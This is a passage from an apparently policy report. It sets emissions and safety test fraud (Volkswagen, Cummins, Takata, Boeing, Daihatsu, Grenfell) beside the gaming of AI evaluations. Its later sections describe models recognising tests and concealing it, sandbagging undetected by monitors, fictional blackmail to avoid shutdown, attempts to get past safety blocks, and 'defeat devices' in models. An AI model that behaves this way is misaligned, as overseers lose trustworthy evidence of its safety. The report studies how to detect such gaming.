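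For a manager deciding in 2006 whether to approve the software, a German prison sentence was about nineteen years away, or longer with appeals. At the 10 per cent annual discount rate used earlier for company fines, a loss nineteen years off counts for about a sixth of its face value. People may not discount prison in the same way, but it is hard to believe that such a remote threat had much influence on a decision tied to a launch date.

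Volkswagen also sought damages from its former executives. In a 2021 settlement, Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, while insurers covering directors and officers were to pay €270 million, about 95 per cent of the total. In September 2025 Germany's top civil court struck down the shareholders' approval of the insurance part because the company had not told them beforehand that the deal freed most other executives from liability (Insurance Journal, *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO*, 2025). Volkswagen wants to reach the same outcome again. A ban on companies reimbursing personal fines would achieve little if insurance bought by the company could cover them instead.

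### Whether the scheme looked profitable in advance

The basic condition makes it possible to estimate how likely exposure had to be for cheating to become unprofitable. Nobody has published Volkswagen's own calculation, if it made one, so the gain per car has to be assumed. At the low end, suppose Volkswagen could have complied by spending $500 a car on better exhaust treatment. At the high end, suppose it could not have sold the cars at all without cheating and would have lost a profit of $3,000 on each. The engineers' conclusion that no compliant engine would sell supports the higher figure. But some buyers would have chosen a petrol Volkswagen instead, so a middle figure of $1,500 seems reasonable.

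The other unknown is the penalty the company expected. The table uses three possibilities: the $20 billion it eventually paid, the $4.3 billion of fines and civil penalties alone, and an amount on the scale of the 1998 settlement. That settlement cost about $800 an engine, including compliance spending, which would be roughly $470 million for 590,000 cars. Each entry is the detection probability below which cheating is profitable.

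| Gain per car | Total gain | Bill of $20 billion | Bill of $4.3 billion | Bill on the 1998 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.3 billion | 1.5% | 7% | 63% |
| $1,500 | $0.9 billion | 4% | 21% | Pays even if exposure is certain |
| $3,000 | $1.8 billion | 9% | 41% | Pays even if exposure is certain |

The figures cover American sales only. They are based on the assumptions that Volkswagen kept its gains when caught, could foresee how many cars it would sell, and cared only about the average outcome. They also leave out the delay between sale and payment. If Volkswagen paid five years after the average sale and could earn 10 per cent a year in the meantime, the 4 per cent in the middle of the table would become 7 per cent.

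With hindsight, the scheme was a bad bet. A 4 per cent chance of exposure over the roughly seven years the cars were on sale is only about 0.6 per cent a year, and a device in hundreds of thousands of cars that anyone could drive and measure was surely riskier than that. But a manager in 2006 had no $20 billion example to consider. The most relevant precedent was from 1998, and judging by that precedent, cheating was profitable in two of the three cases even if the company was certain to be caught.

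The Clean Air Act already allowed a civil penalty of up to $25,000, before adjustments for inflation, for each vehicle sold in breach of its certification rules. For 590,000 cars, the maximum would be almost $15 billion. The authorities had never asked for anything close to that, and a company that looked up what others had actually paid would have found $64 an engine. The paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied also seem to have learned more from actual fines than from rules, which suggests that past payments matter more than the legal maximum.

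Volkswagen sold the same kind of software in far more cars elsewhere (prosecutors in Braunschweig count more than nine million), so its worldwide gain and costs were both larger. The analysis above also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the engineers may never have compared a gain with an expected penalty. They had a deadline and a specification they could not meet, and no one had gone to prison over the truck engines.

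### Cummins and the other later cases

Cummins, one of the seven companies that settled in 1998, agreed in December 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over engines it had supplied for Ram pickup trucks, the largest civil penalty in the history of the Clean Air Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees*, published the following month, describes software that helped the trucks pass the standard tests but weakened their emission controls in normal driving. The authorities alleged defeat devices in more than 630,000 trucks from model years 2013 to 2019, and undisclosed software features in several hundred thousand more, up to model year 2023. Recalls, longer warranties and projects to offset the pollution, such as replacing 27 old locomotives, brought the total above $2 billion.

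The Cummins case looks like a plain failure of deterrence, although the first of these Ram trucks came fifteen years after the 1998 settlement, and the penalty then was tiny. The stronger evidence comes from after September 2015, when Volkswagen's cheating was front-page news and the EPA had warned all manufacturers that it would look for defeat devices using unusual driving cycles. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in early 2017, yet the alleged devices stayed in new Ram trucks until model year 2019. Equipment World's *Cummins to Pay Highest-Ever Clean Air Fine for Ram Pickup Engines* reports that Cummins first disclosed a review of the engines in 2019.

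The repair was only a software update, so engineering was probably not the obstacle. A company that has sold cheating trucks for several years is already liable for them, and openly correcting the new ones invites questions about the old ones. Suppose Cummins had sold 270,000 of the trucks by the end of model year 2015, roughly the number implied by even sales, and expected to pay $2,700 on each. Stopping openly would have cost about $730 million for certain. Carrying on until all 630,000 were on the road risked $1.7 billion, so silence was cheaper on average as long as the chance of exposure was below 43 per cent, even if the later trucks brought no gain. A larger fine per truck would raise both sums in the same proportion and leave that threshold unchanged, whereas a discount for companies that come forward would lower it.

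Fiat Chrysler in 2019, Daimler in 2020 and Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, in 2025 also reached large settlements over diesel emissions. Hino's case was mainly about false test data. The table compares civil penalties, because not every company faced criminal charges.

| Case | Vehicles or engines | First model year, and year found or disclosed | Civil penalty | Per vehicle | Individuals |
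|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven engine makers | 1.3 million | 1988, 1997 | $83.4 million | $64 | None announced |
| Volkswagen | 590,000 | 2009, 2015 | $1.45 billion | $2,500 | Two imprisoned in the US, others sentenced in Germany |
| Fiat Chrysler | 104,000 | 2014, 2017 | $305 million | $2,900 | Three employees charged |
| Daimler | 250,000 | 2009, 2016 | $875 million | $3,500 | None announced in the US |
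| Cummins | 630,000 | 2013, 2019 | $1.675 billion | $2,700 | None announced |
| Hino | 105,000 | 2010, 2022 | $525 million | $5,000 | None announced |

Three of the companies also received criminal penalties: $2.8 billion for Volkswagen, about $300 million for Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary, and a fine of about $520 million plus forfeiture of more than $1 billion for Hino.

After the Volkswagen case, civil penalties per vehicle were roughly 40 to 80 times the 1998 level, but punishing individuals did not become routine. Although Cummins paid a larger civil penalty than Volkswagen, the announcement of its settlement did not name anyone who had approved the software.

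### Offences that never reach a settlement

All five of the later schemes began before September 2015. The Volkswagen case may have put an end to new ones, but the schemes in the table took between three and twelve years to come to light, so one that started in 2018 might well still be hidden. Actual lags are probably longer than those in the table, since the schemes that stay hidden longest are the most likely to be missing from it.

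Continued cheating by companies is also weak evidence that penalties don't work. Suppose ten engine makers are tempted to cheat. If a large fine deters eight of them and the EPA catches the two that cheat, the public record will contain two settlements. It will contain the same two settlements if the fine deters nobody, all ten cheat, and the EPA catches only two. Cummins is the only one of the seven companies from 1998 to appear again in the table, and it is unclear from the record whether the other six were deterred, cheated without being caught, or moved to technology that made cheating unnecessary.

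The cluster of cases after 2015 has a similar problem. The EPA began looking much harder that year, so it would have found more cheating even if cheating was becoming rarer.

Settlements are also negotiated. Volkswagen admitted its crimes, but Cummins settled allegations that no court had tested, and the amount a company pays depends partly on its lawyers, its finances and how badly the government wants to avoid a trial. The figures per vehicle are therefore a poor measure of how serious each offence was, though they are better evidence of what the next company might expect to pay.

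### Testing on the road

Regulators responded to these cases by changing the test as well as the penalty. In 1998 the engine makers had to pass additional tests besides the 20-minute procedure. The additional tests closed the gap on highway driving, but a manufacturer that knows what they are can design for them too.

The EPA's warning in 2015 was better designed. The agency told manufacturers that it would run special tests under conditions reflecting normal driving, but it did not fix the cycles in advance. This is close to what inspection theory recommends, which is to announce the programme but withhold its contents. The policy exposed the software in the Ram trucks, but it worked less well as a deterrent, since that software stayed in production for several years after the warning.

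Volkswagen's settlement required the company to test its own vehicles on the road, using the same type of portable equipment that had been used to detect its cheating. Cummins must keep testing a sample of its repaired trucks over several years. The European Union went further and made road testing part of the approval process, starting with new types of car in September 2017. Software that detects a dynamometer is of little use on a public road, where the route, traffic and weather differ every time. The European rules still limit the temperatures, speeds and altitudes that count as a valid test, so a carmaker could in principle design cars that pollute more outside those limits. But the limits cover far more of ordinary driving than the old laboratory cycle did.

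Better measurement helps only if missing the standard carries a penalty. In July 2025 Congress set the fine for missing American fuel-economy standards at zero, though carmakers must still measure and report their fuel economy. The change left the Clean Air Act's penalties for defeat devices in place.

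## Product-safety cases in which test results were falsified or withheld

Takata and Daihatsu falsified safety tests. Boeing admitted that employees had misled its regulator, and a public inquiry found that companies whose products were on Grenfell Tower had misled the building trade about fire tests. These cases happened even though manufacturers should have stronger private reasons to be honest about safety than about emissions. A faulty airbag or aircraft can kill the people who use it, whereas drivers can't see the extra pollution from a rigged diesel engine.

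### Takata and the limit of a fine

Takata, a Japanese company, sold more than a fifth of the world's airbag systems in 2015. Each airbag has an inflator, which burns a propellant to fill the bag with gas in a fraction of a second. In the late 1990s, Takata began making inflators that used ammonium nitrate, a highly combustible and unstable compound, as the propellant. Some ruptured in the company's own tests.

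Carmakers normally required a passing test report before an airbag went into production, but Takata ran the tests and wrote the reports. From about 2000 to 2015 its executives and staff removed failures and invented results, according to the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. They called deleting bad data "XX-ing". In a 2005 email, a member of the group wrote that there was "no choice" but to send carmakers manipulated data, according to Consumerist's *3 Takata Execs Face Criminal Charges Over Handling Of Deadly Airbag Defect* (2017). The carmakers relied on Takata's figures even though they would have to recall the cars if the airbags were defective.

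Takata's fraud came to light because its airbag inflators ruptured in cars on the road. By the time a grand jury indicted three executives, the inflators had been linked to at least 16 deaths and more than 180 injuries (*U.S. Indicts 3 Former Takata Execs for Conspiracy in Airbag Scandal*). Three former employees helped the investigators and later shared a $1.7 million award. The money came from a reserve fund in Takata's bankruptcy because the government had not yet set up a way to pay rewards under a whistleblower law Congress passed in 2015 (Insurance Journal, 2018). Senior executives had known about the falsified test results for years but disciplined nobody until 2015, according to the US Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*.

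Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in early 2017. The plea agreement put its gain at $481.8 million, and the federal guideline range for the fine was $771 million to $1.54 billion. The actual fine was $25 million because Takata could not afford both a fine in that range and restitution to its victims. Restitution came to $975 million, with $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people.

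The judge considered a larger fine and thought destroying the company would probably have been fair, according to Insurance Journal (2017), but bankruptcy could have delayed the replacement of millions of dangerous inflators still on the road. Takata filed for bankruptcy four months later, and a rival bought most of its business for about $1.6 billion.

Takata's total bill was $1 billion and its gain was $481.8 million, so the fraud was unprofitable on average only if the chance of exposure was above 48 per cent. Even the highest guideline fine alone would have required a chance of 31 per cent. The theory of firms that cannot pay treats their wealth as the limit on the fine, but in Takata's case the state was competing with injured people and customers for the same money well below that limit. A regulator could avoid this by making a developer set money aside or buy insurance before launch,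 but insurance would weaken the incentive if it also covered fines. Takata's plea agreement barred it from seeking reimbursement for any of its payments.

Restitution was also slow. The first payments to the injured came in 2019, when 102 people shared about $9.8 million, according to *Takata begins restitution payments to inflator victims* (2019). Each received between $643 and $608,013.

The three executives were living in Japan when prosecutors announced the charges, and the United States said it would seek their extradition. No trial has followed, and the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata Corporation)* still lists the case as pending. The five Volkswagen employees in Germany were also beyond the reach of US prosecutors. Prosecutors might face the same problem with an AI developer that has staff in several countries, especially if the person who signs the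 test results can choose where to live.

### Boeing and a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its aircraft. FAA staff themselves decided how much training pilots would need for the new 737 MAX, but relied on Boeing for information about how the plane differed from older 737s. A short computer course would be much cheaper for airlines than simulator training, and Boeing had promised one large customer a discount of $1 million a plane if the FAA required simulator training.

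The Boeing 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off. Boeing later admitted that two technical pilots had learned of this change in 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The group left MCAS out of its 2017 report and approved the computer-based course for pilots.

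MCAS then contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. The FAA's training group learned of the change only after the first crash.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer prosecution on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Most of it, $1.77 billion, was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to a fund for victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, equal to the estimated saving from avoiding simulator training, so it only took back the gain, which is not enough to deter.

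Boeing's other losses were far larger. Regulators grounded the MAX for about twenty months, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. At that cost, concealment to save $243.6 million was not worthwhile if it created more than about a 1.3 per cent chance of such a disaster. Probably nobody at Boeing made that calculation. The technical pilots had a target to meet, and they may not have understood how dangerous the software was. A bigger fine on the company would have done little to ease the pressure to meet the target or to improve the pilots' understanding of the software.

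Prosecutors charged only one person, the chief technical pilot. His lawyers argued that engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed and that he was a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after less than two hours. The company had admitted that its employees committed a deception, but none of them has been convicted of it. These outcomes are legally consistent, because a company can settle to limit its losses, while a jury has to be sure what one man knew and intended, which is very hard to prove when information passes through many people. A rule that made a named person responsible for checking and reporting design changes would have given prosecutors a simpler case.

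The settlement required Boeing to improve its systems for preventing and detecting offences. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department found that Boeing had not met its compliance obligations, ch-aviation reports. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms.

In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The agreement doubled the total criminal penalty to $487.2 million. At that level, the expected penalty would exceed what Boeing saved through the deception only if the chance of exposure was above one half.

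Prosecutors argued that a jury trial might leave Boeing with no further punishment (Michigan Public, 2025). The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because he had no authority to refuse. But he wrote that prosecutors' deal with Boeing "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. The families then asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

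Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. Takata had to accept an independent monitor, whom prosecutors picked from candidates the company proposed. It could not hire that monitor for two years afterwards. The Gujarat audit trial suggests that Takata's arrangement was better, but the arrangement came too late to be tested because the company was about to collapse.

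### Daihatsu and the loss of its market

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests for 88,000 vehicles made in Thailand and Malaysia. A whistleblower had alerted the company, according to Claims Journal (2023). Toyota (2023) later announced that an outside committee had found 174 more irregularities, covering 64 models and three engines. The oldest dated from 1989, but most came after 2014.

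Staff reported false results for headrest tests and false test speeds. In some crash tests they set off the airbags with a timer, whereas the cars on sale used a sensor to detect the collision. The tested cars may therefore have performed better than the ones customers bought. An AI developer would be gaming an evaluation in much the same way if it gave its model a stricter filter only during the test.

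CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* reports that the committee's chair blamed the severe pressure placed on staff, who could not raise problems with their superiors. Staff also had little reason to fear exposure. AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* quotes the committee's conclusion that irregularities "would not be detected".

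On 20 December 2023 Daihatsu stopped selling every model it then made, in Japan and abroad (Fortune, 2023). The halt was voluntary, but the government could have forced much of it, because Japanese law lets regulators revoke approvals obtained by fraud. In January 2024 the transport ministry began revoking the approval of three models. It retested others and let Daihatsu sell them again as they passed. After regulators had cleared five models, the factories stayed closed while Daihatsu waited for its parts suppliers, according to Value the Markets' *Japanese carmaker that faked safety tests sees long wait to reopen factories*. Production in Japan restarted in stages from February.

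No reported fine came close to the cost of the production halt. Daihatsu had been making more than 1.7 million vehicles a year, so a full month's halt would mean about 140,000 fewer. If it earned $1,000 on each, it would lose about $140 million a month, not counting customers permanently lost to other makes.

A halt in sales has an advantage over a fine when the gain from gaming is an earlier launch. Suppose Larkfield can launch Wren six weeks early by gaming an evaluation, and exposure means a ban on selling it for *T* weeks. If weekly earnings stay the same, they cancel out, and gaming does not pay when

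*p* × *T* > 6.

With *p* = 0.2, the ban must last more than 30 weeks, whether Wren earns $5 million or $50 million a week. The regulator doesn't need to estimate *g*, and a company with few assets can still lose its sales. But an AI model earns less once a newer one replaces it, so the ban would have to cover Larkfield's later models too. It would also hurt customers who had built their business on Wren. A regulator might hesitate to ban a model used by millions, just as courts hesitate to impose extreme fines.

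Most of Daihatsu's current models passed when the ministry retested them, and Toyota knew of no accidents linked to the cheating, so a fine based on harm would have been small. Staff had apparently cheated to save time on tests that the cars could often have passed honestly. An AI developer facing a deadline could easily do the same with a model that later proves safe, which strengthens the case for basing penalties on what the developer gained by cheating.

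The ministry also told other manufacturers to check their own records. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported irregularities in their tests. Within about a year, one whistleblower's report at a subsidiary had led to disclosures across much of the Japanese industry. The order worked as a cheap audit, although it could reveal only what the companies were willing to report. It is too early to know whether Daihatsu's halt has deterred anyone, since most of the other offences took place before it.

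### Grenfell Tower and its test houses

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. In its final report in September 2024, a public inquiry blamed decades of government failure, among other causes. It found that the tower had combustible cladding and insulation because of "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold them, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*.

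The inquiry described three different ways of misusing a fire test:

- Arconic made the cladding panels, which builders could rivet flat to a wall or fold into trays called cassettes. Tests from 2004 onwards showed that the cassettes burned far more fiercely. Arconic withheld those results from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products.
- Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, passed a large fire test in 2005 and then changed its product. It went on citing the old result for years, even after the new version had failed.
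- Celotex made most of the insulation. It failed a large fire test in early 2014, then passed a second one after adding fire-resisting boards at critical points. It marketed the insulation without mentioning them.

All three companies defended their conduct after the report, as Building Design's *Product manufacturers come out fighting after Grenfell Inquiry’s damning verdict* relates.

Kingspan's conduct has the most obvious equivalent in AI, where a developer may update a model every few weeks and keep quoting evaluation results from an earlier version. A regulator could make each result expire when the model changes, but it would have to decide how large a change must be to count.

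The bodies that should have caught these problems earned fees from the manufacturers. The Building Research Establishment ran the fire tests, and the inquiry found that some of its staff had advised Kingspan and Celotex on how to pass. The BBA failed to reconcile its need to attract and keep customers with the need to be rigorous. The same conflict of interest corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. But the inquiry also judged the BBA incompetent. Paying it from a central fund would have made it less eager to please manufacturers, but would not have given its staff the skill to notice a missing test.

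Police opened a criminal investigation into the Grenfell fire in June 2017 and submitted their last files to prosecutors on 30 September 2026, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). The files cover 54 people and 20 companies, and the possible offences include manslaughter and fraud. The suspects range from builders to public officials, so the number connected with the fire tests is probably much smaller. According to *Grenfell fire charges sought for up to 57 people*, a copy of a BBC report on bbclatestnews.pages.dev, prosecutors have promised charging decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027, and trials are unlikely to begin before 2029.

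The delay is partly due to the size of the case. Investigators examined the roles of 15,000 people and 700 organisations and gathered 165 million electronic files, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met investigation into Grenfell Tower fire on track*. Construction Management reports that the investigation has cost about £150 million. Lawyers expect the long chains of responsibility to make convictions difficult, according to Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*.

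The inquiry may also have slowed the police down, as the officer in charge acknowledged in Housing Today's *Grenfell inquiry 'slowed down' criminal investigation but did not damage it*. If a trial began in 2029, a manager who hid a test result in 2005 would have waited 24 years for it, even longer than Volkswagen's managers waited. But the government had promised witnesses at the inquiry that prosecutors would not use their spoken evidence against them, which helped the public learn what had happened years before any trial. After a serious AI accident, governments would face the same choice between learning the cause quickly and keeping a prosecution simple.

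### Detection and punishment compared

The revenue figures in this table are about $6 billion for Takata in the year to March 2016 and $101 billion for Boeing in 2018.

| Case | First misreporting to exposure | What exposed it | Penalty relative to a year's revenue | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takata | 2000 to about 2015 | Ruptures on the road, then former employees | 17%, of which the fine was 0.4% | Three indicted, none tried |
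| Boeing | 2016 to 2018 | A crash | 2.5% in 2021, of which the fine was 0.2% | One tried and acquitted |
| Daihatsu | 1989, mostly after 2014, to 2023 | A whistleblower | No large fine reported, but sales stopped for weeks | No charges reported |
| Grenfell products | About 2005 to 2017 and later | A fire, then a public inquiry | No criminal penalty so far | No charges so far |

In all four cases, the people who relied on the safety information got it from the manufacturer or a body the manufacturer paid. Routine inspections exposed none of the cases. Three came to light after people had died, partly because deaths make such cases famous. Even so, Takata's inflators and Arconic's panels were on the market for years before anyone outside the companies learned of the bad tests.

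Deadlines or production targets appear in three of the cases, as they did at Volkswagen. They were the main explanation at Daihatsu, prosecutors accused Takata of putting production schedules ahead of safety, and Boeing was determined to avoid simulator training.

No court has convicted an individual in any of the four cases, but the reasons differ. Takata's executives were abroad, the Boeing jury was not persuaded by the prosecution, and the Grenfell investigation took nine years. These cases would have needed different remedies, since extradition would not have helped with Boeing and clearer personal duties would not have brought Takata's executives to Michigan. Volkswagen managers did go to prison, which shows that convictions are possible when investigators find written evidence of a deliberate scheme and can arrest the people involved.

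Other lessons rest on a single case. Takata is the only case in which a court cut a fine because the company was close to bankruptcy. Daihatsu is the only company that lost its market because of the cheating itself; regulators grounded Boeing's MAX because it had crashed. Daihatsu is also the only case that a whistleblower exposed before any known injury. The evidence on captive test bodies is stronger because it also includes the Gujarat trial.

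## Evidence of gaming in AI evaluations and how well it can be detected

Daihatsu crash-tested cars that differed from the ones it sold. The best-documented case of gaming in AI is similar, but the test measured how much people liked a model's answers, not how safe the model was.

### Meta's leaderboard entry

In April 2025 Meta released a family of AI models called Llama 4. It entered one of them, Maverick, on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, but the version it entered was not the one it released to the public. Visitors to the site type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and the version Meta entered briefly came second.

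In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, changed its policies and added the public version to the ranking. That version finished below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in 32nd place according to a user's post reproduced in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

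The benchmark's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not say that the score was for a different model from the one people could download. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

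Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account fits what LMArena found, though he was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found his own company and had criticised the inexperience of Meta's new AI chief.

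The switch became known within days, and anyone could download the public version and compare it. The comparison would have been much harder for outsiders if Meta had kept the model on its own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models.

### Picking the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also entered private versions of their own and ran simulations, and concluded that choosing the best of several versions inflates a company's ranking. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the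 leaderboard.

Chatbot Arena called the criticism misleading because it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. That rule would stop a company from advertising an unreleased model's score, but the company could still release whichever version got the luckiest score.

A developer could also game a safety evaluation by testing many versions of a model and reporting only one that passes. Suppose that Wren, Larkfield's invented model, has a true refusal rate of 95 per cent on dangerous requests and must refuse 97 per cent of a sample of 500 to pass. It will pass by luck about 2 per cent of the time. If Larkfield tests 27 equally safe versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 42 per cent. Every result would be genuine, and an auditor who saw only the passing one would find nothing wrong with it. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard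 to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A regulator could require developers to report every run of a safety evaluation.

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from training on leaderboard data. When they raised its share of the training data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

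All this evidence concerns capability scores, which developers want to be high. As of early December 2026, no public evidence establishes that a developer has deliberately gamed a safety evaluation. That is only mildly reassuring, because most safety results are much harder for outsiders to check than Maverick was.

### Training on the test at Anthropic

The nearest known case to gaming comes from Anthropic's own account. In 2025 the company tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic training models on dilemmas much like those in the test.

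Researchers generated tens of thousands of scenarios and kept transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on responses in which the AI explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such responses reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits.

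In a more effective method, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model to give people good advice about their own ethical problems, a task quite unlike the test. This produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much training data, and the model also did better on a separate assessment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only models Anthropic released after training them on test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. If gaming means improving a test result without a matching improvement in safety, this training probably qualifies. However, Kutasov and colleagues present the training as a poor way to make models safer, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic published it.

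Their result also explains why a separate audit can detect gaming, since training aimed at one test mostly improves the score on that test. But the auditor needs scores from before and after the training, to compare how much each score changed and not just the final gap. Suppose Wren's refusal rate rises from 80 to 99 per cent on the official test and from 70 to 88 per cent on a separate one. The final gap is 11 points, but it was already 10 before the training, so it mostly reflects the separate test being harder.

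### Defeat devices without a designer

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, adapts the concept from vehicle-emissions law and gives it three parts:

- Something in the system distinguishes a test from ordinary use.
- The system changes its behaviour as a result, without declaring the change.
- The change produces a better result on the test's stated measure than the system would get in ordinary use.

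On some tests, a low score is the better result. A model that hides its hacking skill then meets the stated condition for release, even though the test was meant to find out what the model can do.

Applied to Wren, the definition separates cases that look alike.

| Behaviour | Distinguishes tests? | Undeclared? | Better result under test? | Defeat device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield secretly applies a stricter filter to test-like requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
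| Wren has learned to refuse only test-like requests, and nobody has noticed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wren is stricter with requests that look like tests, and tells the user so | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wren is less safe in a language the test left out | No | No | Yes, by accident | No |

The definition does not require intent. A change is "undeclared" if nobody disclosed it, even if nobody knew of it. Ferrara separately classifies a device as engineered if someone put it there and emergent if it arose in training. An auditor can therefore prove that a device exists by varying the inputs and measuring the outputs, without reading internal emails.

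The disadvantage is that the finding does not show who is to blame, since the cases in the first two rows of the table might produce identical test results. A regulator could reasonably use Ferrara's definition to cancel a result or impose a modest fine on the company, but it would need other evidence before banning a manager from the industry.

Ferrara counts Meta's Maverick as a defeat device because queries from the leaderboard went to a different model than the public one. The term fits only loosely, since nothing in the public product detected a test and Meta partly disclosed the switch by calling its entry experimental. A rule requiring the tested and released versions to match would cover such a case more simply.

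### Models that recognise tests

Emergent defeat devices require a model that can recognise when it is being tested, and leading models increasingly can. Researchers usually measure this ability by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI and Apollo Research. O'Brien cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

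| Model and setting | Share | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, "xhigh" reasoning effort: mentioned a test | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, maximum effort: mentioned a test | 50.6% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra on replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff: mentioned a test | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Opus 4.6: correctly identified evaluations | 80% | 72% (its predecessor) |
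| Claude Opus 4.6: disclosed its awareness | 2.3% | 11% (its predecessor) |

Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

Opus 4.6 identified most evaluations but rarely wrote that it had, which suggests that estimates of how often models recognize evaluations can be far too low when they are based on written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor had. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it. That is worrying for audits because a dishonest developer could give the same instruction.

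A good result is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, even though a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. Apollo found little misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model either way, given Astra's high awareness of being tested and the short time Apollo had for testing.

### Fresh and reworded tests

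A developer cannot train a model on a test that does not yet exist, and OpenAI built some of its safety tests after it had finished training Astra. One checks whether the model tries to get around a block after a second model has stopped a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model encounters a warning or a locked resource while doing office work. Sol looked for a way past it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

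These results are better evidence of real improvement than scores on an old test would be. But OpenAI wrote the tests itself and chose which ones to report. It did not explain which tests it had built after training until it issued a correction six days after publishing the system card. An auditor would want that information from the start.

OpenAI also planted a forbidden shortcut in some extremely hard hacking tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had penalised cheating in training but says it had not built training tasks to target this test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the test is good evidence and argues that Astra might be faking good behaviour, but it does not establish that OpenAI gamed the test.

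Rewording a request helps detect a model that behaves well only when the request looks like a test. Ferrara proposes changing one feature at a time. An auditor might put the same dangerous request to Wren as a multiple-choice question, then as a casual message, then through the service that paying customers use. If Wren refuses the first 98 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, the format probably triggers the refusals. A developer can get around this check by training on varied wording, but such training is much closer to real safety work.

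Fresh tests need to measure the same thing as the old ones, but the held-out tests in Dave and colleagues' simulation often did not. Fresh tests also offer little protection against a model that can tell it is being tested even when the test is new.

### Comparing the tested model with the released one

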